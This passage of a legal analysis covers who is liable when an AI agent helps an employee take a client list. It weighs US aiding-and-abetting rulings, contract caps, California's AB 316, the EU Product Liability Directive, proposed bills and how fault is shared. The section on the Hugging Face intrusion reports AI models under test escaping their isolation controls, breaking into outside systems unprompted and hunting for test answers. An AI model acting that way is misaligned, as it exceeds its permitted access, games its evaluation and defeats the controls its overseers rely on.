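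Later rulings reached similar conclusions. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico alleged that gun manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court held unanimously that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), a copyright case, the Court held that an internet provider was not liable merely because it kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. State courts can set their own rules for civil aiding and abetting, but many use similar principles.

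For this claim, it makes almost no difference whether the agent was silent, deceived or overruled. In all three cases, Dana dealt only with a program, and an automated warning does not show that anyone at the developer knew what she was doing. The answer could change if the developer's staff had reviewed an alert about her session, understood it and deliberately kept the service running for her. It could also change if the developer had advertised the agent as a way to take a client list to a new job.

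### Contract terms

The employer has a contract with the developer, so it can claim the $90,000 it spent on the breach without having to argue that the developer owed it a duty. But business software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses and cap the supplier's liability, often at a year's fees. Under such a cap, an employer that pays $24,000 a year can recover no more than that. Many contracts also make the employer responsible for everything its users do, and some require it to reimburse the developer for claims arising from users' misuse.

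US courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, with exceptions for serious fault. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that a fire-alarm company could not rely on its liability limits if it had been grossly negligent in ignoring alarm signals. The agent's exchange with Dana would matter mainly as evidence of gross negligence. Silence or a successful lie would rarely show it. A single warning that Dana overrode probably wouldn't either, but hundreds of similar overrides that the developer knew about and ignored might. In the UK, a business that relies on its own standard terms must generally show that a liability cap was reasonable.

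The customers did not sign the contract, so its cap does not limit what they can claim from the developer. The proposed AI LEAD Act would also protect the employer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would bar enforcement of terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, the statute AB 316 has barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow.

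The ban creates no new duty or right to sue, so the customers must still prove every part of their claim. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence of other people's fault. In Dana's case, the ban would not affect the developer's defence, which is that she gave the order.

The statute matters more if the agent deletes the originals without being asked. It would bar the developer, the employer and Dana, who used the agent, from blaming the software's autonomy. Each could still make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, but that argument depends on evidence, such as earlier deletions or the results of the developer's tests. A developer that never tested for such deletions could not win just by showing that its software acted autonomously.

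### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. National laws must apply the directive's rules to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Dana used the agent on 12 November, so that version would fall under the older rules.

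Only natural persons can claim, though an insurer or a representative body may sometimes bring the claim for them. Dana's employer therefore cannot use the directive, and neither can any customer that is a company. The loss must also result from one of these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
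- destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

The directive's list of damage does not include the copying of data. A customer who lost money because a competitor obtained her details would have no claim under the directive, but she might have one if she developed a medically recognised psychological illness as a result. Deleting the employer's sales records would not qualify either, because they are professional data. If an agent destroyed someone's family photographs, that person would have a much stronger claim.

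The directive's rules favor claimants whose claims qualify. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to do so, the court must presume a defect, though the developer can rebut the presumption. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect or the causal link need only show that it is likely. The manufacturer of a defective model can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the agent that contains it.

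An insider's crime does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim if a defect in the agent also caused the damage, and a contract cannot exclude that liability. Silence, deception and an ignored warning therefore matter only as evidence of whether the agent was defective. The developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

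The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. The GDPR fills part of the gap for Dana's customers because it covers financial loss and distress from a leak. A developer that hosts the agent is usually a "processor", which handles data on the employer's instructions. A processor is liable if it breached its own duties, such as keeping the data secure, or ignored the employer's lawful instructions. It is unclear whether the UK's product liability statute, which dates from 1987, covers software supplied on its own.

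### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing the models' hacking ability with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. The models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. Hugging Face reported about 17,000 actions by the models. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic then found its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests.

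In Dana's case, the user had the wrongful purpose. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, and no employee wanted the intrusion. The legal argument therefore depends on whether the company was reckless in how it ran the test.

Some evidence supports that view. OpenAI reduced the safeguards on models whose task was to exploit security flaws. An internal team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know the significance of what agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. However, OpenAI had tried to isolate the models and had rebuilt the compromised service before resuming the tests. It also had a legitimate reason to reduce the safeguards, because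 it wanted to find out what the models could do before deciding how to protect the public from them.

Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors or Hugging Face could plausibly rely on section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers reckless damage. The section still requires the defendant to have intended the unauthorized access, which makes this route harder. Two cases they cite do not solve this problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student deliberately released a program designed to spread to other people's computers, and in *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the manufacturer deliberately sent an update to its customers' cars. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to keep its models away from outside systems. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had decided how to assess intent for an intrusion caused by an AI system.

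A negligence claim would avoid that problem, and Hugging Face would have a more direct claim than Dana's customers because the models entered its own systems. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment behind every decision to reduce safeguards. The record can help rebut an allegation of recklessness, but it can also prove that the company knew about a risk it did little to control.

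### Proposals in Congress

The main proposal on unintended acts is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It was not law as of 4 December 2026, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

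The proposal fits the Hugging Face intrusion much better than Dana's case. Dana intended the copying, so the developer would argue that nothing unintended happened. The customers would reply that the developer never intended its agent to help a thief. If "unintended" meant unintended by the developer, the developer could be liable for almost every misuse of its product, which would be a far larger change.

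Other members of Congress have different plans. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

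### Whether the developer should pay

The best argument for developer liability is that the developer can often prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should place losses on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same agent and each would have to spend $4,800 to limit its permissions, for a total of $4.8 million. If the developer could build the same limit into the product for $500,000, liability for breaches would give it a reason to do so. The employers cannot inspect the agent or negotiate its settings.

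The argument against holding the developer liable is that an AI agent is a general-purpose tool and Dana deliberately misused it. The developer cannot see her new job or her motives, and honest exports look much like dishonest ones. Suppose staff order a million bulk exports a year and 50 of them are thefts. A filter that stopped 90% of the thefts and wrongly blocked 1% of the honest exports would prevent 45 thefts and block about 10,000 honest exports. Developers afraid of liability might also read far more of their users' prompts, and employers might be less careful with permissions if they expected someone else to pay.

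Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different precautions. It is fair to hold a developer liable if its agent exceeds a user's permissions, because the developer can prevent that without knowing the user's motives. It is much less fair to hold the developer liable because the agent failed to detect that an authorized analyst was about to change jobs.

Some campaigners want AI companies to be liable even when they are not at fault, but only for disasters much larger than the theft of a customer database. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes this for catastrophes such as an AI-assisted bioweapon, comparing advanced AI to blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities.

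### Dividing the $600,000

Suppose a court finds all three parties liable and assigns 70% of the fault to Dana, 20% to her employer and 10% to the developer (these shares are invented). Dana owes $420,000, the employer $120,000 and the developer $60,000. If Dana has no money, whether the other two must cover her share depends on whether liability is several or joint.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the customers cannot recover Dana's $420,000 share. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $600,000 from either company, which can then seek contribution from the other. Some states redistribute an insolvent party's share in proportion to the others' fault. The employer's share is twice the developer's, so the employer would take on $280,000 of Dana's debt and the developer $140,000.

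| Rule if Dana pays nothing | Customers receive | Employer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $180,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several, with Dana's share redistributed | $600,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, no redistribution, customers collect from the employer | $600,000 | $540,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several, no redistribution, customers collect from the developer | $600,000 | $120,000 | $480,000 |

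States use different rules. California generally keeps joint liability for financial losses. Texas usually imposes it only on a defendant more than 50% responsible, so neither company would have to cover Dana's share in Texas. Some states make an exception for intentional wrongs. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a party that negligently failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share. English law generally lets a claimant recover the whole loss from any party liable for the same damage, and that party can then claim a fair contribution from the others.

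The contract can change who finally bears the loss. Suppose the customers collect everything from the employer under the redistribution rule, and the contract's $24,000 cap also applies to contribution claims. The employer could then recover only $24,000 of the developer's $200,000 share and would bear $576,000.
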